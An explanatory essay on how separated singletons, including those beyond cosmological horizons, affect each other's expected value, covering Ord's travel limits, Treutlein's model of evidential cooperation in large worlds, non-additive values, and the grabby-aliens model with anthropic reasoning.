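# Expected value and cooperation among future singletons on distant planets and in other universes

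## What a singleton is and how separated singletons can affect one another

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term to discuss humanity's long-term future, but it can also apply to civilizations beyond Earth. A universe with many civilizations may eventually contain many singletons, some close enough to trade or fight and others too far apart to ever exchange signals. How much a singleton can expect to achieve by its own values depends partly on the others, which might be hostile or might have used the same galaxies if it had not. On some theories of rational choice, it also depends on whether they reason in the same way, even if they never meet.

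### Bostrom's definition

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005, published in a journal in 2006) describes two powers that a singleton would have. It could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, internal or external. It would also have effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and who gets which territory.

The definition allows many forms of singleton, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody else could thwart. Bostrom also allows for singletons with no ruler. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to accept the same values, he would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as one agency. Or a moral code might require its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people follow such a code, and can spot and punish those who don't, joining benefits even people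 who don't care about the code, and it could spread until it coordinates a whole society. A singleton could also contain a great variety of agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might enforce only a few background rules that its inhabitants hardly notice.

All of these can solve global coordination problems. A singleton could stop an arms race, or a race to colonize space in which the competitors burn up the resources they are competing for. The drawback is that a bad singleton ruins a whole civilization, with no rival states left to overtake it or take in its refugees. Bostrom thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. That trend is fairly weak evidence for a forecast, and he himself calls the question open. But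 the question of how separated singletons affect one another arises even if only some civilizations form them.

The definition also has a spatial condition. On Bostrom's account, a government that ruled the whole Earth would still not be a singleton if aliens or self-governing colonies in space were within reach, because it would lack the power to prevent threats from them. An independent colony could attack Earth or ignore its rules, and no higher authority could settle the dispute. The coordination problem that the world government was supposed to solve would recur between Earth and the colony.

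Many singletons can coexist if they are out of causal contact, meaning they are so far apart that no signals, goods or weapons from one can reach another. If two singletons meet, either they merge, or one subdues the other, or, strictly speaking, neither is a singleton any longer. It is still convenient to call them singletons after they meet, as long as the word is understood to describe what each was before. Bostrom does not say whether "within reach" means reachable now or reachable eventually, and in cosmology the difference can be tens of billions of years.

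### Four settings, from neighbours to other universes

In the simplest setting, the civilizations are already in contact, as with Earth and an independent colony on Mars, or two civilizations in one galaxy that exchange signals. Ordinary physics would let them interact in any way that states do, though with longer delays.

Some civilizations have no contact yet but could meet later, depending on how far apart the expansion of space carries them. Gravity holds our galaxy together with the 54 other members of the Local Group, but the distance to everything outside that group keeps growing, and on the standard model of cosmology it grows at an accelerating rate. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates how this limits travel. He uses comoving distance, which divides out the expansion, so a faraway galaxy stays at roughly the same distance. Measured this way,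 light slows down as space expands, covering 1/*a* light years per year, where *a* is the scale of space relative to today. Since *a* eventually grows exponentially, light can only ever cover a finite comoving distance from now on.

From the Big Bang to the infinite future, light can travel 62.9 billion light years. It has covered 46.4 billion of them in the past 13.8 billion years, which leaves 16.5 billion. Everything we could still affect lies within a sphere of that radius, which contains about 20 billion galaxies. Ord calls this sphere the affectable universe, and cosmologists call its border the event horizon.

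Two civilizations can meet across a greater distance than either could cross alone, because each can set out towards the other. For two that both start today, Ord's limits come out like this:

| Distance apart today | What is still possible at up to the speed of light |
|---|---|
| up to 8.2 billion light years | a ship from one can visit the other and return |
| up to 16.5 billion light years | a signal from one home can reach the other home |
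| up to 33.0 billion light years | their ships can meet somewhere in between |
| beyond 33.0 billion light years | no meeting, however long they wait |

These are upper bounds. If both civilizations travel at only half the speed of light, their domains touch only when they start within 16.5 billion light years of each other. An earlier start extends the limits. A civilization that set out when the universe was one billion years old could reach 43.6 billion light years, so its ships could meet ours from a starting point about 60 billion light years away. The maximum starting distance is 79.4 billion light years, for a hypothetical civilization that began at the Big Bang.

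Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years the Local Group will be cut off from all other groups of galaxies, and that the other groups will become isolated at around the same time. Any meeting between groups has to happen before then. The affectable volume is already losing about three galaxies a year, but it would take 50 million years to shrink by one per cent.

Civilizations beyond those distances are in the same space as ours but can never meet us, though we may well see their galaxies. Tamara Davis (2025), in *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, puts the event horizon at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how much expansion has stretched the light), which means that most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it. We see them as they were long ago and will never see them as they are today. *Future and Origin of our Universe* points out that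 we also could not send the beings there even a message saying "we are!"

The usual view is that space extends far beyond what we can see. Ord reports that cosmologists generally expect the pattern of galaxies to continue outside all these spheres much as it does inside, and that even a finite universe is very probably much larger than the spheres. Nobody can check this directly. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* stresses that horizons limit what observation can establish about the largest scales, and leaves room for a "small universe" in which we can already see everything there is. An article in Nautilus calls infinite space "a reasonable default view", which seems about the right strength of claim.

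The claim that these singletons can never meet is less certain than it was a few years ago. Davis explains that an event horizon exists only if the expansion keeps accelerating, which depends on dark energy, the unknown component that drives the acceleration. The standard model, ΛCDM, treats dark energy as a constant (the Λ). But the team behind DESI, a survey of more than 20 million galaxies, combined its distances with data on supernovae and the cosmic microwave background and found 3 to 4 sigma evidence that dark energy varies over time. *ΛCDM* (2025) reports this result but is cautious about the formula behind it, because the best fit, taken literally, would mean that we live at a very special moment, just after dark energy suddenly appeared and then faded. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), a different 20-year galaxy survey has since published final results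 that do not quite fit the standard theory either.

If dark energy fades, distant civilizations may not stay separated forever. In the model of *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026), acceleration ends between 27 and 92 billion years from now, and expansion continues but slows down. No event horizon remains, so any two civilizations in the same space could in principle meet, given enough time. Ord writes that in this kind of future, an expanding civilization in an infinite space would sooner or later run into others on every side, however rare they are, although most of the matter along the way may have decayed before anyone arrives. The wide range of dates shows how far the model has to extrapolate, so permanent separation is still the standard expectation for now, though not an established fact.

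The most remote setting is other quantum branches or other universes. In *Parallel Universes*, Max Tegmark sorts proposed parallel universes into four levels. Level I is space beyond our horizon, which he regards as uncontroversial. Level II consists of other regions produced by cosmic inflation (a burst of very rapid early expansion), possibly with different physical constants. Level III consists of the branches of quantum mechanics. If the wavefunction never collapses, every outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch. Level IV contains worlds with different fundamental equations.

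Everything from Level II upwards is conjecture. Tegmark thinks these levels can be part of testable science, but he concedes that physicists must solve a severe "measure problem" before the theories yield testable predictions. The problem is roughly that nobody knows how to weigh different kinds of worlds and observers against one another. He also notes that the quantum branches have historically been the most controversial level. *Many Worlds in Context* (2009) describes parallel universes in general as at least as controversial as they are popular.

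For deciding what to do, it makes no difference whether a civilization is 100 billion light years away or in another quantum branch, because nothing passes between it and us in either case. Johannes Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, therefore uses "multiverse" for any universe large enough to have causally disconnected parts, including distant regions of ordinary space. Those regions may contain enough civilizations even if there are no other universes or quantum branches. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, conclude that there are infinitely many civilizations exactly like ours, and infinitely many that differ from ours in every way that physics permits.

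### Expected value

The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose a singleton can send a fleet to settle a distant galaxy, or keep the resources at home, where they would yield 50 units of whatever it values. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the galaxy is empty, in which case settling it is worth 100 units, and a 30% chance that another singleton is already there, in which case it loses 40 units in the fight. (The numbers are invented.) The expected value of sending the fleet is

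0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 40 = 58,

and 58 is more than 50, so the fleet should go. If the chance of finding the galaxy occupied were 40%, the same sum would give 44, and the fleet should stay. Nothing about the fleet or the galaxy's resources has changed between the two cases, only the estimate of how many others are out there.

The units measure value by the singleton's own standards. A cruel singleton can do this calculation just as well as a kind one.

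### Two identical programs

In that example, the other singleton affects ours through ordinary causes. Treutlein uses a prisoner's dilemma between two computer programs with identical source code to introduce the idea that agents out of contact also matter to each other's decisions.

Each program outputs either "cooperate" or "defect", and neither can observe or influence the other. If both cooperate, each gets 3 units. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

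Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes. One program's output has no effect on the other's, so a causal decision theorist treats the chance that the other program cooperates as a fixed number *p*. Defecting then has an expected payoff of 5*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, while cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*p*. Defecting yields more whatever *p* is, so both programs defect and get 1 each.

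Evidential decision theory judges an act by what one should expect given that one does it, including what the act indicates about others. The two programs are identical and face the same problem, so they will produce the same output. If this one cooperates, the other does too, and the payoff is 3. If it defects, the other also defects, and the payoff is 1. An evidential decision theorist therefore cooperates.

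Cooperating can be the better choice even if the match is imperfect. Let *m* be the probability that the two programs give the same output, whichever output this one gives. Cooperating then has an expected value of 3*m* and defecting has an expected value of 5 − 4*m*, so cooperating is better if *m* is above 5/7, or about 71%. The threshold depends on the payoffs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out functional decision theory in 2017. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs. The theory also recommends cooperation here, but because the same computation produces both outputs rather than because one output is evidence about the other.

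The labels are slightly imprecise, because some variants of causal decision theory also recommend cooperating with a copy, as Treutlein notes.

One objection is that when a program cooperates, this only changes what it should predict about its copy, not what the copy was going to do. *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, replies that in a lawful universe, flipping a light switch doesn't change what was going to happen either. On this view, acting only ever means choosing the act that best shifts your predictions towards your goals.

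That reply only partly succeeds, because a causal decision theorist can still insist that the light would have stayed off if the hand had stayed still, and deny that anything comparable holds between the two programs. This denial is awkward for exact copies, since the same deterministic code can't return two different answers to the same input. It is much easier to maintain for agents who merely resemble each other. Distant civilizations with values different from ours can at best resemble us, so most of the disagreement is about how much resemblance such a connection requires.

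### Caring about places beyond reach

None of this would matter to a singleton that cared only about its own domain, as some might. One that wanted only its own survival, for example, could ignore the rest of the multiverse. But many values aren't limited by location, and someone who wants more happiness or less pain usually wants it everywhere. According to CLR's post, many ethical theories, including most versions of consequentialism (which judges acts by their outcomes), give no weight to distance, so suffering is bad wherever it happens.

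It would also be strange to stop caring about people because they are beyond the event horizon. *Concluding Perspective* makes a similar point about what is real. It considers galaxies too faint for today's telescopes, then galaxies that will come into view only in the remote future, then galaxies that never will, and questions whether any of them are less real than the ones before. The same reasoning applies to moral concern. About three galaxies will pass out of our reach this year, and if people live in them, it is hard to see why their pain would stop mattering when that happens.

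Even granting all that, such concern makes no practical difference for a causal decision theorist who simply adds up value across places. No available act affects the value produced in places beyond reach, so that value is the same for every option and drops out of the comparison. (In an infinite world the total may not be well defined, which is a problem for everybody.) For an evidential decision theorist it need not drop out, because the amount of value one should *expect* elsewhere can depend on what one does here. Proposals for evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which agents help each other's values without any contact, start from this point, as does the related idea of acausal trade, in which each side models or simulates the other.

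Distant places can matter even to a causal decision theorist if they don't value the world as a simple sum of the value in each place. Treutlein gives the example of someone who cares about average well-being across the multiverse. Whether one more moderately happy life raises or lowers that average depends on how well everyone else is doing, including people we could never reach.

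## The expected value of an act when many separated agents also act

A singleton that cares about distant places can't observe the civilizations beyond its reach, so it has to estimate how much value there will be by its own standards from its beliefs about how many others there are, what they value and what they do with their resources. Treutlein wrote the most developed model of this in 2018 and revised it heavily in 2023. He wanted to analyse evidential cooperation in large worlds, which Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, had proposed with only a simple calculation. But the core of the model is a way of adding up value across separated agents, whether or not they cooperate.

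### Players, types and beliefs

In Treutlein's model, each player is a universe containing one civilization. He uses "universe" broadly, to mean a region that never comes into causal contact with the others. Treating a whole civilization as one player is a stretch for one like present-day humanity, but more natural for a singleton.

There are *n* players, each with a type. A type consists of an agent's values, circumstances and options, including how much it could do for every other type's values. Two singletons that both want happiness belong to different types if one has a rich galaxy and the other a poor one.

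A single random draw assigns types to all the singletons. Each singleton knows *n* and the probabilities behind the draw. It then learns its own type, but not the others', and updates its beliefs to *p*(*t′*|*t*), the probability that a singleton of type *t* gives to any particular other singleton being of type *t′*. This update matters because a singleton's own type can be evidence about the others. If civilizations tend to turn out alike, a singleton that learns it values happiness should expect more of the others to value happiness than it did before.

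A strategy lists one action for each type, so all singletons of the same type do the same thing. Treutlein considers this plausible because they have the same information and options. He also assumes what he calls anonymity, which means that beliefs and payoffs depend only on types, not on which universe someone lives in. With a million singletons and two types, a full description of everyone's actions then has only two entries.

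### The formula

Suppose that the value a singleton gets is a sum of separate contributions, one from each singleton including itself. This is additive separability. In slightly simplified notation, Treutlein's formula for the expected value that a singleton of type *t* gets is then

EU(*t*) = *u*(*t*→*t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t′*|*t*) × *u*(*t′*→*t*).

Here *u*(*t′*→*t*) is the value that a singleton of type *t′* produces with its chosen action, measured by the standards of type *t*. The first term, *u*(*t*→*t*), is the value our singleton produces by its own standards.

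The sum (Σ) runs over all types, including *t*, because some of the other singletons may share our singleton's type. It weights what each type would contribute by the probability of finding that type in a given universe, which gives the expected contribution of one other singleton. Because of anonymity, this value is the same for each of the other *n* − 1 singletons, so we multiply it by *n* − 1.

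This multiplication is valid even when the types of different singletons are correlated, because the expected value of a sum always equals the sum of the expected values. Correlation changes how widely the total might vary, but not its expected value.

The second term grows with *n* while the first stays constant, so Treutlein drops the first term when *n* is large. This is safe only if the others together are expected to contribute far more than the singleton produces for itself, which is not always the case.

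### A thousand and one singletons

Suppose 1,001 singletons in separate regions each have 100 units of resources. Each holds one of two sets of values, A or B, and thinks every other singleton is equally likely to hold either. Spending *x* units on A or B in one region yields √*x* of that value there, and value adds across regions. The square root is a simple way to represent diminishing returns, since the first 25 units yield 5 and the next 75 yield only 5 more. Resources spent on B are worth nothing by the standards of A, and vice versa.

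Without any cooperation, every singleton spends everything on its own values. An A-singleton gets √100 = 10 from its own region. Each of the others gives it 10 if that singleton also holds A and nothing if it holds B, so 5 on average. The total is

10 + 1,000 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 5,010.

The A-singleton's own region supplies 10 of these 5,010 units, or about 0.2%. A B-singleton gets the same numbers for B. The share falls quickly as the number of singletons rises:

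| Singletons in total | Expected value for an A-singleton | Share from its own region |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 50% |
| 11 | 60 | about 17% |
| 101 | 510 | about 2% |
| 1,001 | 5,010 | about 0.2% |
| 1,000,001 | 5,000,010 | about 0.0002% |

The figure of 5,010 is an average, and the actual total may be quite different. If the types are independent, the number of A-singletons among the 1,000 others has a standard deviation of about 16, so the total typically differs from 5,010 by about 158 units, or 16 times what the singleton's own region produces. If instead the others are all alike, with a 50% chance that they all hold A and a 50% chance that they all hold B, the total is either 10,010 or 10, and its expected value is still 5,010. Treutlein assumes that agents maximize expected utility, so they regard these two situations as equally good, though someone averse to risk might not.

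### What a choice changes

The 0.2% describes where the value comes from. It doesn't measure how much of the value depends on what the singleton decides, and causal and evidential decision theory disagree about that amount.

Suppose the A-singleton considers spending 50 of its units on B. Its region would then produce √50, or about 7.07, units of each value. If it reasons causally, it treats the other regions' 5,000 units of A as fixed and compares a total of 5,010 with about 5,007. Sharing would lose it about 2.93 units of A, the same as if no other region existed. This is a small percentage of the total, but the choice matters just as much, because a unit of value is worth the same however much value exists elsewhere.

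Treutlein proves a general version of this. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. An additively separable and anonymous game has essentially one Nash equilibrium, in which every type maximizes its own values in its own universe and disregards everyone else. As before, what the others contribute is the same for every option, so it drops out of the comparison. In the example, this removes 99.8% of the value.

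An evidential decision theorist uses the same formula but conditions the second term on the act, so that term can differ between options. A 1% shift in what the others produce would be worth 50 units, five times what the singleton produces at home.

But being linked to many others favours sharing only if enough of them have different values. Suppose that sharing is evidence that the other A-singletons share too, but no evidence about the B-singletons. On average there are 500 other A-singletons, and each would also produce 2.93 fewer units of A. Sharing would then lower the expected total by about 1,467 units, so this singleton has a far stronger reason to keep everything for A than a causal decision theorist has.

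Treutlein has a small example in which this can be worked out exactly. There are two equally likely types and two possible acts. The cooperative act produces 2 units for one's own type and 2 for the other type, while the selfish act produces 3 for one's own type and nothing for the other. Players of the same type always act alike. With only two players, the selfish act wins even if the two types' choices are perfectly linked. Cooperating gives 2 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 4, and being selfish gives 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5. With ten others, perfect linkage gives 22 for cooperating and 18 for being selfish, so cooperating wins. (He writes of ten players in total, but his figures fit ten others.)

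By the same calculation, for any number *N* of others, cooperating is better if it raises the probability that the other type cooperates by more than ½ + 1/*N*. With one other player, the required increase is more than 150 percentage points, which is impossible. With ten it is more than 60 points, and with a thousand it is just over 50. The 1/*N* comes from the player's own sacrifice, which becomes negligible in a large world. The ½ comes from the sacrifices of everyone else of its type, which remain significant because they grow in number along with the potential benefactors.

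Most of the other agents may reason in ways unrelated to ours. Treutlein extends the model by splitting each type into agents whose choices are linked to ours and agents whose choices are independent. The independent ones cancel out of the comparison, just as everyone does in the causal calculation, so *N* should count only the linked ones. If 1% of a thousand others are linked, *N* is 10 and the threshold is 60 points. If 1% of a billion are linked, the threshold is practically 50.

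In a very large world, the case for cooperation is weakened little if linked agents are rare overall, but it is weakened more if they are rarer among the other type than among one's own. An A-singleton might reasonably think that agents who share its values are also the most likely to reason as it does. Much of the linkage would then be with agents of its own type, which doesn't support cooperation with the other type.

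### When value does not add up

All of these sums rely on additive separability. To test for it in a game with two players and two acts, we can check whether one player's payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection add up to the same total as that player's other two payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma between identical programs in the previous section fails this test, since 3 + 1 is 4 and 5 + 0 is 5. If the lone defector got 4 units instead of 5, the game would pass.

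*Appendix*, a companion document to an online post on cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, shows that this one unit makes a practical difference. Alice doesn't know whether Bob's choice is tied to hers. If it isn't, he cooperates with some fixed probability. When the lone defector gets 4, Alice should cooperate if she thinks the chance of a tie is above 1/3, whatever she believes about an untied Bob. When the lone defector gets 5, her threshold is between 1/3 and 1/2 and depends on how likely she thinks an untied Bob is to cooperate.

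The document then gives an informal proof that in additive games of this kind the threshold is always

(what cooperating costs Alice) ÷ (what Bob's cooperation is worth to her),

with no term for Bob's default behaviour. This is a considerable convenience for singletons. A civilization that nobody can observe might do almost anything by default, and with additive values one doesn't need to know what that is in order to choose. (One still needs it to estimate the total.)

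Additivity fails when agents can meet. Suppose our singleton and another are each deciding whether to send a fleet to the same galaxy, with the payoffs from the earlier fleet example. For ours, staying home is worth 50, settling the galaxy unopposed is worth 100, and a fight is worth −40. Sending the fleet therefore improves its result by 50 if the other stays home and worsens it by 90 if the other sends a fleet too. Because the effect of our fleet depends on what the other singleton does, there is no separate contribution to add to a total. Treutlein can assume additivity for location-independent values like happiness only because his players are permanently out of contact, so singletons that might one day reach each other need a different treatment.

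Even without any contact between singletons, the value of what one spends can depend on what the others spend, if returns diminish across the whole multiverse. In the running example, returns diminish within each region and the results are then added up. Suppose instead that A-singletons care about the square root of everything spent on A anywhere. Someone might value great works of art this way, caring less about each additional one. If 500 other singletons each spend 100 units on A, the total value without our singleton is √50,000, or about 223.6. Our singleton's own 100 units raise it to about 223.8, so its whole region adds only about 0.2. If no one else spent anything on A, the same resources would add 10. A singleton with such values therefore has to know what everyone else is doing to work out what its own spending achieves, even if it counts only the causal effects.

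Average views, which are prominent in ethics, are another exception. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, divide theories of value by whether the value of a world is the sum of what each individual contributes. Total utilitarianism is additive in this sense, as is prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, but average utilitarianism is not.

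They also show that the difference may matter less than it seems. If there is a large enough background population that our choices don't affect, average utilitarianism agrees in practice with critical-level utilitarianism, an additive view on which a new life adds its welfare minus some fixed threshold. If *N* people have an average welfare of *w*, adding one person with welfare *v* changes the average by (*v* − *w*)/(*N* + 1). When *N* is enormous, the denominator is almost the same for every option we have, so the options rank by the sum of *v* − *w* over the people we add, and the threshold is *w*, the average welfare of everybody else.

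In an otherwise empty world, the average view prefers creating 10 people with a welfare of 9 to creating 100 people with a welfare of 8. If a million other people already exist with an average welfare of 5, it prefers creating the 100, because their welfare exceeds that average by a total of 100 × 3 = 300, compared with 10 × 4 = 40 for the 10. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations may be large enough for results like this to matter in practice.

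This preserves additivity for causal decision theorists, who can treat everyone beyond reach as background. It is less clear that it does so for evidential decision theorists, because the theorem requires a population that stays the same whatever we choose, and in their view what we should expect of distant populations may depend on our choice. If an act is linked to only a tiny fraction of distant civilizations, the rest can still serve as the background, but the approximation may fail if the fraction is large.

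### One prior, a known number and a single decision

Treutlein derives everyone's beliefs from a common prior, so all singletons start from the same probabilities and differ only because each has learned its own type. Suppose they all begin with a 50% chance that nine in ten singletons hold A and a 50% chance that nine in ten hold B. A singleton that learns it holds A should be 90% sure that A is the majority type. It should therefore assign an 82% probability (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) to any other singleton holding A, which raises its expected total from 5,010 to 8,210. By the same valid reasoning, B-singletons are 82% confident that any given other singleton holds B, so both types expect to be in the majority.

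A common prior allows this disagreement but rules out many others. If A and B are equally likely under the prior, the probability an A-singleton assigns to another singleton holding B must equal the probability a B-singleton assigns to another holding A (18% in this case). A-singletons could not, for example, assign 50% to others holding B while B-singletons assign only 10% to others holding A. Yet real civilizations with different histories and sciences might well disagree in this way.

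This is a small problem when calculating an expected total, because a singleton can put its own beliefs into the formula. It becomes serious when a singleton has to predict what others will do based on *their* beliefs, including their beliefs about that singleton. Treutlein calls the assumption unrealistic, at least for humans, and says that relaxing it could reduce the gains from cooperation or break the analysis completely.

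The players also know how many of them there are, which no actual civilization does. This assumption is fairly harmless because the formula is linear in *n*. A singleton that thinks there are either 101 or 1,899 others, with equal probability, can use the average of 1,000 and gets 5,010 again. Using the average fails if the number is related to the types, for example if crowded universes tend to produce more B-singletons. The number also has to be finite, although Treutlein thinks that a universe large enough for his purposes is most likely infinite.

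Treutlein is more worried about the number of types. Values may vary along a continuum, so that hardly any two civilizations want quite the same thing. Suppose the 1,001 singletons draw from 1,000 equally likely, non-overlapping sets of values instead of two. An A-singleton then expects one of the others to share its values. Without cooperation, its expected total is 10 + 1,000 × 0.001 × 10 = 20, half of which comes from its own region. For the rest of the world to dominate, a large *n* is therefore not enough. Values must also fall into a few big clusters, and Treutlein leaves open whether they do.

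Finally, Treutlein assumes that everyone decides once. The decision is a commitment, such as adopting a policy for all later choices, and no one revises it after learning more about their situation. He considers this plausible if agents can bind themselves, or if they never learn enough for it to matter. Humans seem poorly placed to bind themselves. A singleton might be able to, since nobody inside its domain can overrule it, but it would also have billions of years to learn more. If an A-singleton decided to spend half its resources on B and later found strong evidence that hardly anyone holds B, it would have a reason to reverse the decision, and so would every other A-singleton that found the same evidence.

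## How much of the universe other civilizations would use anyway

Treutlein's singletons know how many others there are and can never reach each other's resources. Real singletons would have to estimate the number, and some of their neighbours might be close enough to use whatever resources they left behind. The A-singleton from the running example has 100 units of resources. If its civilization had died out before leaving its home planet, a neighbour might have arrived a few billion years later and used 60 of those units, while the other 40 would have been too far away for anyone to reach.

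If a civilization would use 100 units of resources by expanding, and others would use 60 of those units if it never expanded, its replacement share is 60%. With a share of zero, expansion would bring all 100 units into use, and with a share of 100%, expansion would only change who gets them. The share doesn't measure what the others would do with the resources.

Nobody has observed another civilization, so any estimate of this share has to start from the history of life on Earth and the fact that the sky looks empty.

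### Hard steps

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) modeled what they call "grabby" civilizations. A grabby civilization expands in every direction at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and keeps that space unless another grabby civilization takes it. A civilization like ours, which sees no others, can't arise inside that space.

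The estimate of when these civilizations appear uses an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Dead matter has to pass through a series of steps, such as simple life and then complex life, to become an advanced civilization. Some of these steps are hard, meaning that their average waiting time is much longer than a planet stays habitable. If a hard step has an average waiting time of *a*, the chance that it happens within a much shorter time *T* is about *T*/*a*. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in sequence within *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ.

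If evolution has to pass six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 2⁶ = 64 times as likely to produce a civilization, and one that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely. Researchers have confirmed the same power law in cancer, where one cell has to collect several unlikely mutations, usually six or seven in humans.

Hanson and colleagues estimate *n*, the number of hard steps, from the timing of events on Earth. In the model, on the rare planets where every step happens in time, the habitable window splits into *n* + 1 parts of equal average length, one for each hard step, however hard it is, and one for the time left over at the end. Earth's window is about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. Setting 5.4/(*n* + 1) equal to 1.1 gives *n* = 3.9. But life first appeared after only about 0.4 billion years, and the same calculation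 with 0.4 gives *n* = 12.5.

So two facts about one planet lead to estimates that differ by a factor of three. Easy but slow steps would lower the number, while hard steps that happened before Earth formed, or that are still ahead of us, would raise it. The power also tends to be higher for a whole galaxy than for a single planet. The paper uses 6 as a middle estimate, which it calls conservative, and treats anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

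### Why humanity looks early

About 95% of stars will outlive the Sun, and some will last about two thousand times as long. If planets around these stars can support advanced life, the power law implies that nearly all advanced life should arise there, in the very distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity is among the earliest 1% of arrivals for almost any values of the other inputs. With six hard steps, humanity is among roughly the earliest 10% even if no planet stays habitable for longer than 10 billion years.

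Their explanation is that independent civilizations have a deadline for appearing. The calculation above assumes that one civilization's appearance doesn't affect whether others appear later. But if grabby civilizations fill the universe over the next several billion years, planets around long-lived stars won't have time to produce independent civilizations. Any civilization that sees an empty sky must have arisen before the deadline, and our date is unremarkable among those civilizations.

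### Rate, speed and the time to contact

The model has only two parameters besides *n*, one of which sets how often grabby civilizations appear. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by treating today's date as a random draw from the dates when such civilizations begin, so that humanity is equally likely to have any rank in the order of arrival.

They do this even though humanity may never become grabby. They point out that someone on a strange planet who can tell that they could jump 1.3 metres has learned something about its gravity, whether or not they jump. This seems right, but it depends on our time and place being typical of those where grabby civilizations begin, and we have no second example to check this against.

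The last parameter is the speed of expansion. On average, when a new grabby civilization begins, others already control between a third and a half of the universe. If they expanded slowly, their territories would usually look far larger in our sky than the full moon. If they expand at close to the speed of light, their light arrives only shortly before they do, and most places that could have seen them are already inside their territory. We see no such territories, so the paper concludes that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

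Hanson and colleagues think they can estimate each parameter to within a factor of about four. For two of the combinations they simulate, the middle half of the outcomes looks like this:

| | Half the speed of light, *n* = 6 | Three quarters of the speed of light, *n* = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the universe when a grabby civilization begins | 15.3 to 21.2 billion years | 13.5 to 16.0 billion years |
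| Further time until it would meet another | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 to 880 million years |

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness" estimates that each civilization will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the paper's density of 70 million galaxies per cubic gigaparsec (a gigaparsec is about 3.3 billion light years), neighbouring civilizations would be roughly 0.4 to 2.5 billion light years apart. Ord's affectable universe, which contains 20 billion galaxies, would have room for about 700 to 200,000 civilizations. In this model, other civilizations eventually fill all of space, so humanity's replacement share would be close to 100%.

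Civilizations that never expand add little to the share, because they use few resources. They may also be scarce. By the paper's middle estimate, we should expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if non-expanding civilizations outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one. A ratio that high would also suggest that we are less likely to expand ourselves.

### Red dwarfs and quiet machines

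Humanity's early date is not puzzling if planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable. These planets orbit close to their star, so one side may permanently face it, and stellar flares may strip away their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that such arguments hold only if advanced life must follow a path like Earth's. Ocean worlds, for example, would avoid most of these problems.

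This is a fair reply to the claim that such planets can't support life at all, but a weaker one to the claim that life there develops more slowly. Life around a dim star may have less energy available, and so fewer chances per billion years to complete each evolutionary step. If each of six hard steps is ten times less likely per billion years, the chance of completing all six falls by a factor of a million, which cancels the benefit of the planet lasting ten times as long.

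Expansion might also be invisible to us. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that expanding machines could leave much weaker signs than the grabby model assumes, so an empty-looking sky rules out only loud civilizations. Hanson and colleagues allow for this. Their timing argument still works as long as we would notice being inside someone's territory, but they lose the evidence that civilizations expand quickly. Slower neighbours would still take the space eventually, unless the expansion of the universe carries it out of reach first.

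### What our own existence is evidence for

The estimates differ mostly because they are based on different rules for reasoning from the fact that we exist, and philosophers don't agree on which rule is right.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as everyone in a civilization that hasn't yet expanded. This favours theories in which observers like you are typical of that class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all *possible* observers, so a theory gains probability in proportion to the number of observers it predicts in your situation.

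Anthropic decision theory, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2011, changes how much each possible world matters in a decision but leaves its probability alone. If a world contains a thousand exact copies of you, you are in effect choosing for all of them, so someone who cares about total value should give that world a thousand times the weight. For such a person, the theory recommends the same acts as SIA.

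*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) illustrates the effect of weighting worlds by how many copies of us they contain. It compares three densities of civilizations: one per 10¹⁰ stars, one per 10²⁰, and one per 10³⁰. The observable universe contains about 10²² stars, so the highest density would mean about 10¹² civilizations, and at least one of them would almost certainly have reached us by now. The middle density would mean about 100, and it isn't surprising that we haven't met any of those. A sufficiently large world contains copies of us at either of the two lower densities, but 10¹⁰ times more of them at the middle one. Anyone who weights worlds by copies, and who initially found these two densities about equally plausible, should therefore act as if the middle one were nearly certain.

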